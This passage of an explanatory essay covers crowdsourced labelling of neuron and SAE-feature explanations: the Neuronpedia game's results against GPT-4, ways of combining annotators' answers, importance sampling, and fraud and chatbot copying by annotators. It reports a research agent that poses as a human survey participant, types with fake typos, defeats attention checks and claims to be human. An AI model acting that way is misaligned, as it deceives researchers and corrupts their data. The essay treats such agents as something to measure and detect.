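Lin listed the balance between fun and usefulness among the game's most significant flaws. A designer who cares only about fun can make thousands of easy puzzles and let players win. Winning a word game such as Wordle feels fair because the puzzle has a definite solution, but neurons have no official answer, and some have no good explanation at all. Lin was optimistic that clever changes to the game would help, and some regulars were happy to contribute even if it was less engaging than a commercial game. Lin also planned easy practice puzzles, which would have helped beginners.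 But players who can see that a worse explanation has beaten theirs will still find the score unfair, even if the game offers hats and leaderboards.

### Did the players beat GPT-4?

Lin reports that Neuronpedia collected over 10,000 explanations from users, and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. We would expect the same result if players' scores on each neuron had the same distribution as GPT-4's, so it doesn't show that players did better. The number of explanations is not the problem, because with 10,000 independent ones, chance would rarely move the share by more than one percentage point.

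Repeated attempts make the result harder to read. Suppose a player submits three explanations for a neuron, all drawn from the same distribution as GPT-4's single one. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the player's best attempt beats GPT-4 three times in four. In general, the best of k attempts wins with probability

k / (k + 1)

Some players submitted more than one explanation for the same neuron. One apologised in the comments on Neuronpedia for "spamming answers" while trying to find a higher-scoring phrasing. Another resubmitted a slightly worse answer because the better one did not show up as beating GPT. If Lin counted every attempt, half is still what we would expect if players were as good as GPT-4. If he counted only the best attempt for each neuron, and players typically made several, half would mean that their individual attempts were worse than GPT-4's.

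Players could also choose when to compete, voting for GPT-4's explanation if it looked good and writing their own if it looked bad. In the extreme case, they would write only for the half of neurons on which GPT-4 scored lowest. If their scores had the same distribution as GPT-4's, and the two scores on a neuron were unrelated, they would win 75% of the time. The real effect was probably smaller, because a neuron that is hard for GPT-4 tends to be hard for people too. It still favours the players, as does the chance to read GPT-4's explanation before writing. Someone who adds a missing detail to that explanation has usefully improved it, but has not shown that they would have done better alone.

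However, the 50% may understate how good the players' explanations were, because flaws in the score meant that players who noticed the colour before "cat", or the rest of "shelled", could lose to a worse explanation. It is also unclear whether the players' explanations and GPT-4's were scored on the same texts. OpenAI had published its own scores for GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 small, and Lin does not say whether he used those or rescored the explanations with the game's scorer. If he used the published scores, some of the difference could come from the choice of texts.

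The result is compatible with players being somewhat better than GPT-4, equal to it or somewhat worse. It is good evidence for the weaker claim that members of the public without technical training can write explanations that are often competitive with GPT-4's on this score. A better test would assign neurons at random, hide GPT-4's explanation and count only first attempts. Scoring both explanations on texts that neither writer had seen would remove most of the remaining doubts, and reporting the average difference in score would show how much the winners won by.

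### Why the game closed, and what remains

Lin hoped to fine-tune existing models, training them further on the players' explanations so that they could explain neurons accurately. There is little sign that this happened. In his 2025 history of the site, he mentions neither such a model nor a separate release of the players' explanations. That year he also published all of Neuronpedia's public data, over four terabytes with more than 50 million explanations. The players' explanations, if included, make up at most about 0.02% of these.

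Chen notes that other researchers have since fine-tuned models to write explanations. At least one team did so without players. They had a language model write many descriptions, ranked them with a simulator and trained a smaller model on the best. If a simulator judges the explanations, a project can replace the players with a model that makes more attempts. Human explanations would have been more valuable where the simulator was wrong, as with "shelled", but the game gave those explanations low scores.

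The game closed in early 2024. Lin explains that it was interesting but "not the most impactful use of an interpretability platform", because it served only one part of one research question. With guidance from Joseph Bloom, a researcher who trained sparse autoencoders, he turned Neuronpedia into a general tool for researchers. Money had also been short. When Lin opened the game to the public, its three-month grant was about to run out and he had been covering some of the bills himself. The new version received a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety.

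Lin does not cite bad data or a lack of players as reasons for closing the game, so the closure is weak evidence against crowdsourced labelling in general. Within a year of the launch, researchers had shifted their attention from neurons to SAE features, and a game about the neurons of one small model had lost much of its scientific purpose.

For a while, visitors could still submit explanations and have them scored, as players had. After Bloom and his colleagues published a set of directions for GPT-2 small, Lin put them online and invited anyone to explain them. Lin's own explanation of a direction related to Star Wars scored 96. A modified version of OpenAI's method also remained in use for machine-written explanations, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*.

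Today, Neuronpedia mainly displays explanations written by language models. It has three for one feature of Gemma 2, a Google model: "references to scoring systems and evaluations", "'score' and related game/evaluation terms" and "score of". Each was written by a different model, and an automated account requested at least one. Visitors can press a button to get a new machine-written explanation. Programmers can contribute code, and researchers can supply their own features and data.

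Feature pages also have space for comments and user-made lists. These could partly replace the game, since a single comment that "she" is part of "shelled" can save the next researcher from a mistake. But nobody earns points for commenting, and with tens of millions of features, most pages will probably never get a comment. One Neuronpedia page, for a feature that promotes the word "level", has no comments, and no user has added the feature to a list.

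## Combining the answers of annotators who make mistakes

A study that uses people instead of GPT-4 to judge explanations has to allow for their mistakes. The most detailed attempt to do this for neurons is *Beyond Top Activations* (2026; first version 2025), a Mechanical Turk study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues. They wanted to find out, at a price they could afford, which of five automatic labelling methods writes the best explanations. Each worker saw an explanation with 15 photographs and selected the photographs it described.

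The team scored explanations by correlation, the measure from the "cat" and "animal" example, because Oikarinen and colleagues had shown in their earlier paper that ratings of top-activating images measure only recall. But correlation also depends on the many images that don't activate the neuron, which makes raters' mistakes far more harmful.

### Rare concepts

Suppose an explanation fits 1% of 50,000 images, and a rater errs on 23% of images, the team's estimate for Mechanical Turk. The rater accepts 385 of the 500 matching images and 11,385 of the other 49,500, so about 97% of the accepted images don't match. A rater who errs on only 13% of images would still accept 435 matching images and 6,435 that don't match.

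This greatly lowers the correlation. If the neuron has an activation of 1 on the 500 matching images and 0 on the rest, the explanation is perfect and should score 1. With answers from one rater who errs 23% of the time, it scores 0.13.

### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

The simplest remedy is to ask several raters about each image. If m raters answer 1 for yes and 0 for no, the organiser can use their average,

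average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

or the majority answer, which is yes when the average is above a half. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) calls the average a "naive soft" label. It preserves the raters' disagreement, which a majority vote discards.

Majority voting doesn't help enough when the concept is rare. If three raters each err 23% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong 13% of the time and accepts about 6,650 images that don't match. Even a majority of nine raters would accept about 1,730 images that don't match and only 483 that do.

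A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. The 1979 Dawid-Skene model instead estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the model using a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of the probability of each answer given each possible truth. For a yes/no question, the table has only two unknown numbers: how often the annotator misses a match and how often they accept something that doesn't match. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) also covers a simpler, symmetric version in which the two numbers are equal.

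Nobody knows these error rates in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the right answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the model to combine people's judgements of emotional states in short videos, sets out the procedure:

1. Estimate the most likely answer for each item from everyone's labels.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
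4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met, such as a fixed number of rounds.

As *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains, the finished model amounts to a weighted vote. In the symmetric version, annotator j, whose error rate is ηⱼ, has the weight

wⱼ = log((1 − ηⱼ) / ηⱼ)

A yes adds the annotator's weight and a no subtracts it. The weight is 2.9 for an annotator who errs 5% of the time, 1.2 at 23%, 0.4 at 40% and 0 at 50%, where answers are no better than chance. One annotator with a 5% error rate can therefore outvote two with a 23% error rate.

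The model assumes that, given an item's true label, annotators make their mistakes independently. When they don't, the model can reduce the weight of an annotator who is right. Suppose Ana and Ben both mistake wolves for dogs, while Chloe tells them apart. Ana and Ben outvote Chloe in the first round, so the computer records her correct answers as errors and reduces her weight. Galaxy Zoo's weighting carried the same risk because it also gave more weight to people who agreed with others.

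The model also needs many answers from each person to estimate their error rate. A typical Mechanical Turk rater who completes one task of 15 images usually makes between one and six mistakes, so their estimated error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 40%, even if their answers were checked against the correct ones. The model therefore suits regular contributors to a volunteer project much better than the many visitors who leave after one session.

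### A rule that takes rarity into account

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues use a simpler model, with one error rate η for all raters. They combine it with a prior β, the probability that the explanation fits an image before anyone has looked at it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a match after the ratings:

P(match | ratings) = β·P(ratings | match) / [β·P(ratings | match) + (1 − β)·P(ratings | no match)]

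If raters err independently, this simplifies to

odds of a match = β/(1 − β) × ((1 − η)/η)^(number of yeses − number of noes)

and the probability is odds / (1 + odds). With η = 0.23, each yes multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and each no divides them by the same number. The next table shows the probability of a match when every rater says yes.

| Prior | One yes | Two yeses | Three yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
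| 1% | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 15% | 37% | 66% |
| 50% | 77% | 92% | 97% |

If a concept fits 1% of images, three raters who all say it fits an image are still probably wrong. With more accurate raters, who erred only 13% of the time, the probability that it fits would be 6% after one yes, 31% after two and 75% after three. If the prior were 50%, two yeses from these raters would raise the probability to 98%.

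The rule uses these probabilities directly, without rounding them to yes or no. In the example of the perfect explanation, three raters per image lead to these scores:

| How the three answers are combined | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.22 |
| Bayesian rule, prior 5% | 0.35 |

The prior is too high in this example, since the concept fits only 1% of the images, but correcting it raises the score only to 0.36. *Beyond Top Activations* likewise reports that priors between 2% and 20% all worked well with real raters. The choice of prior probably matters little because changing it mostly rescales the probabilities, and rescaling doesn't affect correlation.

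A score of 0.35 is still far from 1. Real raters' mistakes probably distort the score less than this, because few raters would see a mountain goat in a photograph of a car. To measure the effect of real mistakes, the team ran a validation study with ten neurons from ResNet-50, an image classifier. Nine raters judged each of 600 images per neuron, and the team checked their answers against the labels that come with the images. With three raters and 180 images per neuron, the expected error in the correlation was around 25%.

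The researchers also tried a different prior for each image, taken from SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. This reduced the expected error to around 20%, but it also makes the result depend heavily on SigLIP. If SigLIP puts the chance of a match at 1% and two of three raters say yes, the combined estimate is only 3%. If SigLIP puts it at 90% and all three raters say no, the estimate is still 19%.

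### Mistakes that raters share

All these calculations assume that raters err independently, and the team's own figures suggest otherwise. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The raters in the validation study reached 0.395. If each had erred independently on 23% of images, two raters would have agreed on 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646 of them. Chance agreement on a yes/no question is at least 0.5, so kappa could not have exceeded (0.646 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.29. The actual kappa was higher, so the raters must have tended to make mistakes on the same images.

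The team also fitted a model in which the error rate varies between combinations of image and concept. In the version that best matches the ratings, the average error rate is again 23%, but it is above 50% for about 12% of combinations. For these, most raters give the wrong answer, and adding more raters only makes the mistake look more certain. (Some of the "mistakes" may be errors in the answer key, although the researchers chose categories that they considered fairly unambiguous.)

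Combining ratings with this more realistic model gave slightly worse results than assuming one error rate for everything. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that even nine ratings are too few to tell how difficult an image is.

Better raters would probably help more than a better formula for combining their answers. When three of the researchers rated a sample of the validation images, their kappa was 0.774. Crowd workers in the main study reached only 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for the other network. The researchers blame the low agreement on careless answers, ambiguous images and bad explanations. One labelling method sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can match to photographs.

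### Showing raters the images that matter

Having three raters judge all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per explanation, so the team had to choose a sample. A random sample contains few examples of a rare concept. If an explanation fits 1% of images, a random sample of 180 includes fewer than two matches on average, and 16% of such samples include none.

Importance sampling solves this by showing some images more often than others and then correcting for it. The best probability of choosing image x is proportional to

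|ā(x) · c̄(x)|

where ā is the neuron's activation and c̄ is whether the explanation fits the image, both rescaled as in the correlation formula. This favours images that contribute most to the correlation, such as a strongly activating image that also fits a rare concept. But the organiser doesn't know c̄ before asking the raters, so the team used SigLIP's estimate. It also drew from all images at random 20% of the time, in case SigLIP was wrong:

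q(x) = 0.8·q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2·p(x)

Each rating is weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of choosing the image in an ordinary random sample. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample therefore counts a tenth as much. Images that SigLIP scores as irrelevant can still be chosen, and they then count up to five times as much.

The researchers estimate that this sampling cuts the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and that the Bayesian rule cuts the number of ratings per image by a factor of three. Together they reduce the cost of the study about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 with random images and a majority vote to $2,160. The team's poster for an earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, put the saving at about 60-fold, so the exact factor is uncertain.

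Most of the reduction in ratings comes from how the images are sampled. In a simulation, majority vote with random images needed 40 times as many ratings as the full method, and the Bayesian rule with random images needed 25 times as many. Switching to the Bayesian rule alone therefore reduced the number of ratings by a factor of only 1.6, presumably because random samples contain so few matches.

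Importance sampling helps least with the concepts that SigLIP detects poorly, which are the ones where human labels are most needed. The team grouped ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP detects their concepts, and simulated samples of 180 images. For the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP detects almost perfectly, importance sampling reduced the average error from 68% to 9%. For the 217 whose concepts it barely detects, the error fell only from 27.1% to 26.8%.

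An organiser can also choose images by the square of their activation instead of using SigLIP. In the team's simulation, this method worked less well than using SigLIP but still much better than random sampling. It would be easy to adapt to features of language models, since researchers already have the activations.

### The study and its ranking

The main study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B-16, a newer classifier. Five methods explained each neuron, giving 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. For each pair, the team collected three ratings on each of 180 images, or 540,000 ratings in total. A task with 15 images took about 15 seconds and paid 5 cents, or roughly $12 an hour, and Mechanical Turk charged another cent per task. Agreement was low, as described above, even though the raters, all in the United States, had each completed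 over 10,000 approved tasks with an approval rate above 98%.

The team chose three raters per image because of its budget. Additional raters become worthwhile with a larger budget, but with a smaller one it is better to show more images, each to fewer raters.

Linear Explanations searches for concepts that predict a neuron's activations across their whole range. It normally combines several concepts, but the team limited it to one here. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also choose from existing concepts. DnD and MAIA use language models to write explanations, and MAIA, which uses GPT-4o, can also run experiments on a neuron. The table shows each method's average correlation using SigLIP alone, raters' answers combined with SigLIP's prior, and raters' answers combined with the same 5% prior for every image.

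| Method | ResNet-50: SigLIP alone | ResNet-50: raters, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50: raters, 5% prior | ViT-B-16: SigLIP alone | ViT-B-16: raters, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16: raters, 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
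| DnD | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column and also won under a plain majority vote. The researchers think this is because it is the only one of the five methods designed to explain all of a neuron's activations instead of just the strongest. They attribute the poor results of DnD and MAIA to overly specific explanations and uneven quality. MAIA was also expensive, at $65 for the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for the others.

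All the scores are low. The researchers conclude that explanations need to improve or that networks need to become easier to interpret. Some neurons had no simple explanation, such as one in ResNet-50 that responds to both trains and invertebrates. Several neurons in ViT-B-16 scored much higher, with correlations above 0.5, including one for mountain goats. Rater mistakes probably lower the scores too, as in the example where a perfect explanation scored 0.35. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging any one explanation.

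### Do people and SigLIP agree?

Researchers could skip the raters if SigLIP ranks methods as people do. SigLIP alone appears to give almost the same ranking as the raters' answers combined with SigLIP's prior. The two agree on which method is better in 19 of 20 comparisons (ten pairs of the five methods on each of two networks).

But this comparison used SigLIP to choose most of the images, supply the prior and help the winning method, Linear Explanations, find its explanations. Linear Explanations used the same version of SigLIP as the automated evaluation. If SigLIP mistakes goats for sheep, the method may label a goat neuron "sheep", and the prior will then make "sheep" more probable for the same photographs. The choice of images is less of a concern because the weights correct for the sampling on average.

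With the 5% prior, SigLIP is no longer used to combine the answers, and agreement falls to 16 of the 20 pairs. On ResNet-50, DnD moves from fourth to third, 0.0006 behind CLIP-Dissect, while INVERT drops from second to fourth. On ViT-B-16, the last three methods are in the reverse of SigLIP's order. The drop shows that the near-perfect agreement came partly from using SigLIP in the prior. It doesn't show that people and SigLIP really disagree, because most of these differences are smaller than their margins of error.

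The evidence that Linear Explanations is the best method also becomes weaker. On ViT-B-16, its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.088 to 0.008, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). On ResNet-50, the lead is just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.06). Linear Explanations still significantly outperforms INVERT, DnD and MAIA on both networks. The researchers repeated the analysis with a prior from SigLIP 2 and found much the same ranking as with SigLIP, but this is not an independent check because SigLIP 2 is a newer model from the same family.

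The most independent support comes from another test, which used categories from other image collections. For each category, the researchers found the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation best matched the category's name and measured how well that neuron detected the category. The neurons chosen using Linear Explanations did best in all three collections, though in one they scored only 0.727 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.726.

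The raters alone could hardly have outweighed SigLIP. In the validation study, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation without SigLIP's prior, and the main study collected only 540. The team recommends using SigLIP alone for projects that can afford fewer than 100 ratings per explanation, combining both for 100 to 1,000, and using human ratings alone only above 1,000. At 0.4 cents per rating, collecting 1,000 ratings for each of the 400 explanations from the top two methods would cost $1,600, less than the original study. That would be a fairer test of the winner, but detecting a difference as small as the one on ViT-B-16 would also require more neurons.

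The comparison is also limited because the team used SigLIP's scores to choose which methods the raters would see. The study therefore couldn't show whether those scores were unfairly low for excluded methods such as MILAN and Network Dissection.

The researchers also warn that non-expert raters may be biased towards simple descriptions and against complex ones that require specialist knowledge. Combining answers can't supply knowledge that none of the raters has. If three raters can't recognise an Alpine ibex, they may all reject a correct explanation. The researchers recommend expert raters for specialised subjects. They also expect methods based on language models to do better on SAE features, which are less polysemantic than the neurons in this study.

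### Free-text answers

None of these rules works directly on written explanations, because someone must first decide which answers mean the same thing. Deep Reveal used a program to merge synonyms, but it missed some of them.

The Dawid-Skene model needs a fixed list of possible answers and becomes unmanageable when the list is long. With K answers, each annotator has K × (K − 1) unknown error rates. That is two for a yes/no question but 999,000 for a list of 1,000 labels, far more than any annotator's answers could determine. With a plain list, every mistake also counts as equally wrong unless the organiser adds more structure, even though "animal" is a much better answer than "brown snake" when the right label is "dog".

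The earlier plan for 10,000 image features avoids these problems because other people judge each label with yes/no answers. If several people write labels for one feature, the organiser can keep the label with the highest correlation. The plan allows for 150 ratings per label, which the team estimates is just enough for people to add something to SigLIP's judgement. Collecting 540 ratings per label, as in the main study, would take about 1,500 hours at one second per image. For text, it would take 15,000 hours at ten seconds per passage, and testing three candidate explanations for each feature would triple that.

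## Careless, dishonest and machine-written answers

Dishonest raters can do far more damage than honest ones who make random mistakes. Suppose five raters judge whether an explanation fits a feature, and each independently errs 23% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 8% of the time. But if one person runs three of the five accounts and always clicks "yes", the majority accepts every bad explanation. The Dawid-Skene model can make matters worse by giving the three accounts extra weight because they agree.

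### Kinds of bad answers

The simplest fault is clicking without looking, and measured rates vary a lot. For *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, a psychology study, researchers asked 509 people from a paid panel to type the word "fiSH" with exactly those capitals. About 14% typed something else or nothing. In *A mental model of obesity*, 98% of panel members correctly recalled an instruction from an earlier question. The difference between the checks may explain some of the gap, since a person can read the questions and still miss a capital letter.

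Annotators who write explanations can take a different shortcut by entering "words in English text" for every feature. A computer can find repeated answers, but an honest annotator may also write "computer code" many times if the SAE has hundreds of code features. Checking the explanations against random inputs is a better test, as it is for any label that is too broad.

Players may also aim for points instead of accuracy. Two friends in an ESP-style game can agree to type "a" for every picture. Random pairing prevents this when thousands of people are online, but not when only a dozen regulars are. *AVeCQ* (2023), which describes a crowdsourcing system, warns that workers may report what they expect the group to say if their rewards depend on the group's final answer.

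One person may run several accounts, which researchers call a Sybil attack. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that 40.8% of its Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. This may indicate coordination, but people who share a network can also have similar addresses.

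Vandals want the result to be wrong. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) notes that colluding workers can defeat a majority vote. The damage they do depends on who decides which features each annotator labels. If vandals hold 10% of the accounts and the organiser assigns five annotators to each feature at random, vandals will be in the majority on about 0.9% of features. If annotators choose their own features, three vandals can form a majority on any feature they pick.

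### Gold questions and attention checks

Gold questions, or traps, catch random clicking well. *Benchmarking Soundtrack Recommendation Systems with SRBench* (2013) added one trap for every five regular yes/no questions and rejected workers who had answered at least 100 questions but got fewer than 65% of the traps right. With 20 traps, someone who guesses has a 13% chance of passing this threshold, and an honest rater who errs 23% of the time has a 7% chance of failing it. At one trap per five regular questions, traps would add about 170 hours to the 830 hours of checking in the earlier plan for 10,000 image features.

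*Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) recommends that test questions make up 10% to 20% of the total and have a mix of yes and no answers, so that nobody can pass by always giving the same answer. An organiser also needs a large supply of test questions. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), workers recognise and flag those that come from a small pool. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) adds that a person with many accounts can identify the test questions and answer only those carefully.

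For rating tasks, the organiser can easily make gold questions by pairing one feature's explanation with another feature's examples. If the two features are unrelated, the right answer is nearly always "no". Prediction tasks need no separate gold questions, because the organiser already has the real activations. Someone who guesses at random on ten two-way choices has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right.

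Written explanations are harder to test because real features have no official explanation to check them against. The organiser can instead invent a feature that follows a known rule, such as a colour followed by "cat". A computer searches a text collection and records an activation of 1 wherever the rule applies and 0 elsewhere. Annotators see the matching passages in the same layout as a real feature's examples. Someone still has to read each explanation, but can compare it with the rule. An invented feature with two unrelated rules would also show whether annotators report both meanings of a polysemantic feature.

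Real neurons with known functions are another source, such as the final-layer neurons that Oikarinen and colleagues used to test scores. Both kinds are unusually clear, so a good result shows that an annotator is paying attention, but not that they can explain a messy SAE feature. Regular annotators might also learn to recognise an invented feature by its neat activations, unless the organiser adds some weak and irrelevant ones. A language model would probably explain the coloured cats correctly, so organisers can't use planted features to detect annotators who copy from one.

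### Reputation, hidden scores and expert review

A worker's good reputation on a platform is little guarantee of careful, honest work. Xu and Malkin accepted only workers with approval rates above 98%, but still suspected most of those from Mechanical Turk of using AI. A project can instead keep its own records of annotators' work, but a reliable annotator can later become careless. Stricter identity checks make it harder to open extra accounts, but also put off casual volunteers.

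Hiding scores makes them harder to game. A Neuronpedia player could keep rewording an explanation until its score rose. An organiser could show an instant score on one set of passages and base the leaderboard on a second, hidden set. Wording that happens to suit the first set would then do little to improve a player's ranking. However, every explanation would need a second score, and players would get less immediate feedback. Flat rewards, which *AVeCQ* mentions as a common remedy, remove the incentive to guess the group's answer, but also some of the incentive to make an effort.

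Expert review works for open-ended explanations because the expert doesn't need an answer key. If a share s of someone's explanations is bad, an expert who checks n of them finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Checking ten of an annotator's explanations has an 89% chance of finding at least one bad one if the annotator gets 20% wrong, but only a 40% chance if the rate is 5%. If 1,000 people took part, checking ten explanations from each would mean reading 10,000, as many as the whole project needs. An expert could instead check ten from each of the 100 most active people, who would do about four fifths of the work. For text features, with 15 passages to read per check, those 1,000 checks would take about 42 hours.

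A language model can first remove obvious nonsense. Pew Research Center used one to judge whether people had tried in good faith to answer an open-ended survey question, and reports agreement of 91% to 98% for the individual categories. Such a filter would catch "yes" or random letters but would probably miss a fluent, vague explanation.

### Answers written by language models

Asking people to explain an answer in their own words used to be a good way to catch bots, but it became less reliable within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a synthetic-text detector that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They caution that other tasks may suit language models less well, but explaining a text feature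 also involves reading passages and summarising what they have in common.

Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use when a participant copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk met at least one of these criteria. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI.

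Later in 2025, Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* showed that software can complete surveys without human help. His agent, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, answers as an invented person with a given age, education and income. It remembers its earlier answers and types one key at a time, with typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. When asked to type 17 if human or the first five digits of pi if a language model, it typed 17 every time.

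This proves that such agents are possible, but not that they are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood did not test whether an agent could keep an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and past behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured the use of AI agents on seven platforms with five tests that they had first tried on 211 people in person. Retraction Watch describes another study, which Prolific funded, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

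| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Pasting patterns or admitted AI use | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failed at least one of five tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |
| Prolific-funded study, from Retraction Watch | Text probably not written by a human | About 16% | Under 1% (12 companies) |

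Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial interest in the last result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. But Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found few suspicious answers on Prolific, where the 6% failure rate did not differ significantly from the 2.4% among people tested in person. Autonomous agents therefore seem to be rare on the better platforms. These tests may miss people who ask a chatbot for help, who are the greater concern for written explanations. Mechanical Turk did worst in every comparison. It also announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so a new project would have to recruit elsewhere.

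The most effective of the five tests looked for unnatural typing and pasting. Others used questions that language models can answer but most people can't, or instructions in transparent text that only software reads. Together, the five tests caught every fully autonomous agent except one, whose designer knew the tests in advance. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so only someone with a motive other than money, such as vandalism, would use it. A game that repeats the same tests for months would also let players learn them.

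Milder measures have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used language models despite such a request. The request is easy to add, though, and it also affects some AI agents. Claude's browser agent refused to complete the survey in all 30 trials that included it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of participants then gave useless answers such as "yes".

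Researchers also rely on some doubtful signs of machine-written answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of these, 44 had noticed answers from language models, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

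### Why copying is worse for feature labelling

When an organiser collects feature labels from people as an independent check on machine-written explanations, even a correct machine-written answer is a problem, though it would do no harm in many other labelling jobs. If an annotator pastes the examples into a chatbot, the project pays for a second machine explanation and records it as a human one. If the two explanations agree, the first appears to have passed a human check. A mistake like GPT-4's reading of "she" in "shelled" could then enter the data a second time, recorded as human confirmation.

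Copying also hides real differences between people and machines. If a share c of the "human" explanations comes from a model as good as the one under test, then

measured difference = (1 − c) × real difference

The number of explanations needed to detect a difference grows with 1/(1 − c)², where c is the share of explanations that were copied. A comparison that needs 300 explanations from each side when everyone is honest would need about 350 if 8% were copied, 860 at 41% and over 11,000 at 83.7%. An organiser who doesn't know c might conclude that people and machines explain features equally well.

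### Scoring annotators against each other

Comparing annotators can expose vague explanations even when nobody knows the right one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates language models by giving each answer credit for helping a judge, itself a language model, predict the other answers:

score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If this method were applied to people, the answer "dogs" would earn credit for making another annotator's "canine pets" more likely, although the words differ. "English text" would earn almost nothing because it barely helps predict what anyone else wrote. However, annotators who paste text from the same chatbot would score very well, since their answers help predict each other.

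Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a remedy for multiple-choice questions. The organiser first has a language model answer them. On a yes/no question, an annotator gains a point for giving the same answer as a colleague. The annotator loses a point if their answer matches the colleague's answer to a different question, one to which the model gave the same answer as it gave to the first.

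Suppose a model accepts ten explanations, and careful people would reject five of them. Two careful annotators agree on all ten, but their answers to different questions match only about half the time, so each scores about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An annotator who copies the model accepts all ten. The copier's answers match a careful colleague's half the time, whether the questions are the same or different, so the copier scores 0. Two copiers also score 0, because their answers always match in both cases.

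The researchers tested this on real ratings of chatbot answers, after replacing some workers with simulated cheaters. They measured how often a random honest worker scored higher than a random cheater. When the cheaters copied GPT-4, this happened 85% of the time on average with the researchers' method, compared with 68% with Dawid-Skene and 65% with simple agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, the figure for Dawid-Skene was 41% or less, meaning it usually rated cheaters above honest workers.

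The method is best at recognising people who know something the model doesn't. If the model is right about every feature, careful annotators also score close to 0, and the organiser can't tell them from copiers. The method also works better when the organiser uses the same model as the cheaters. For written explanations, it could score the yes/no judgements of the people who check them, but not the writing itself. (The researchers also suggest a version for text.)

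### Paid workers, volunteers and players

Paid workers earn more per hour if they finish sooner, which encourages random clicking, pasted answers and extra accounts. Volunteers gain nothing by faking answers. Galaxy Zoo's team excluded only 36 people for repeat voting, though this check would have missed ordinary carelessness. But anyone, including vandals, can join an open volunteer project. All the rates of AI use given earlier come from paid participants, and the rates for volunteers may be quite different.

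Volunteers may still use a chatbot for innocent reasons, and Rilla and colleagues mention translation and better wording. A Persian speaker might work out what a feature responds to and then have a chatbot polish the English, but the chatbot could replace a precise observation with a smoother, vaguer phrase. The organiser should ask for rough notes in any language and give people a way to say that they used AI.

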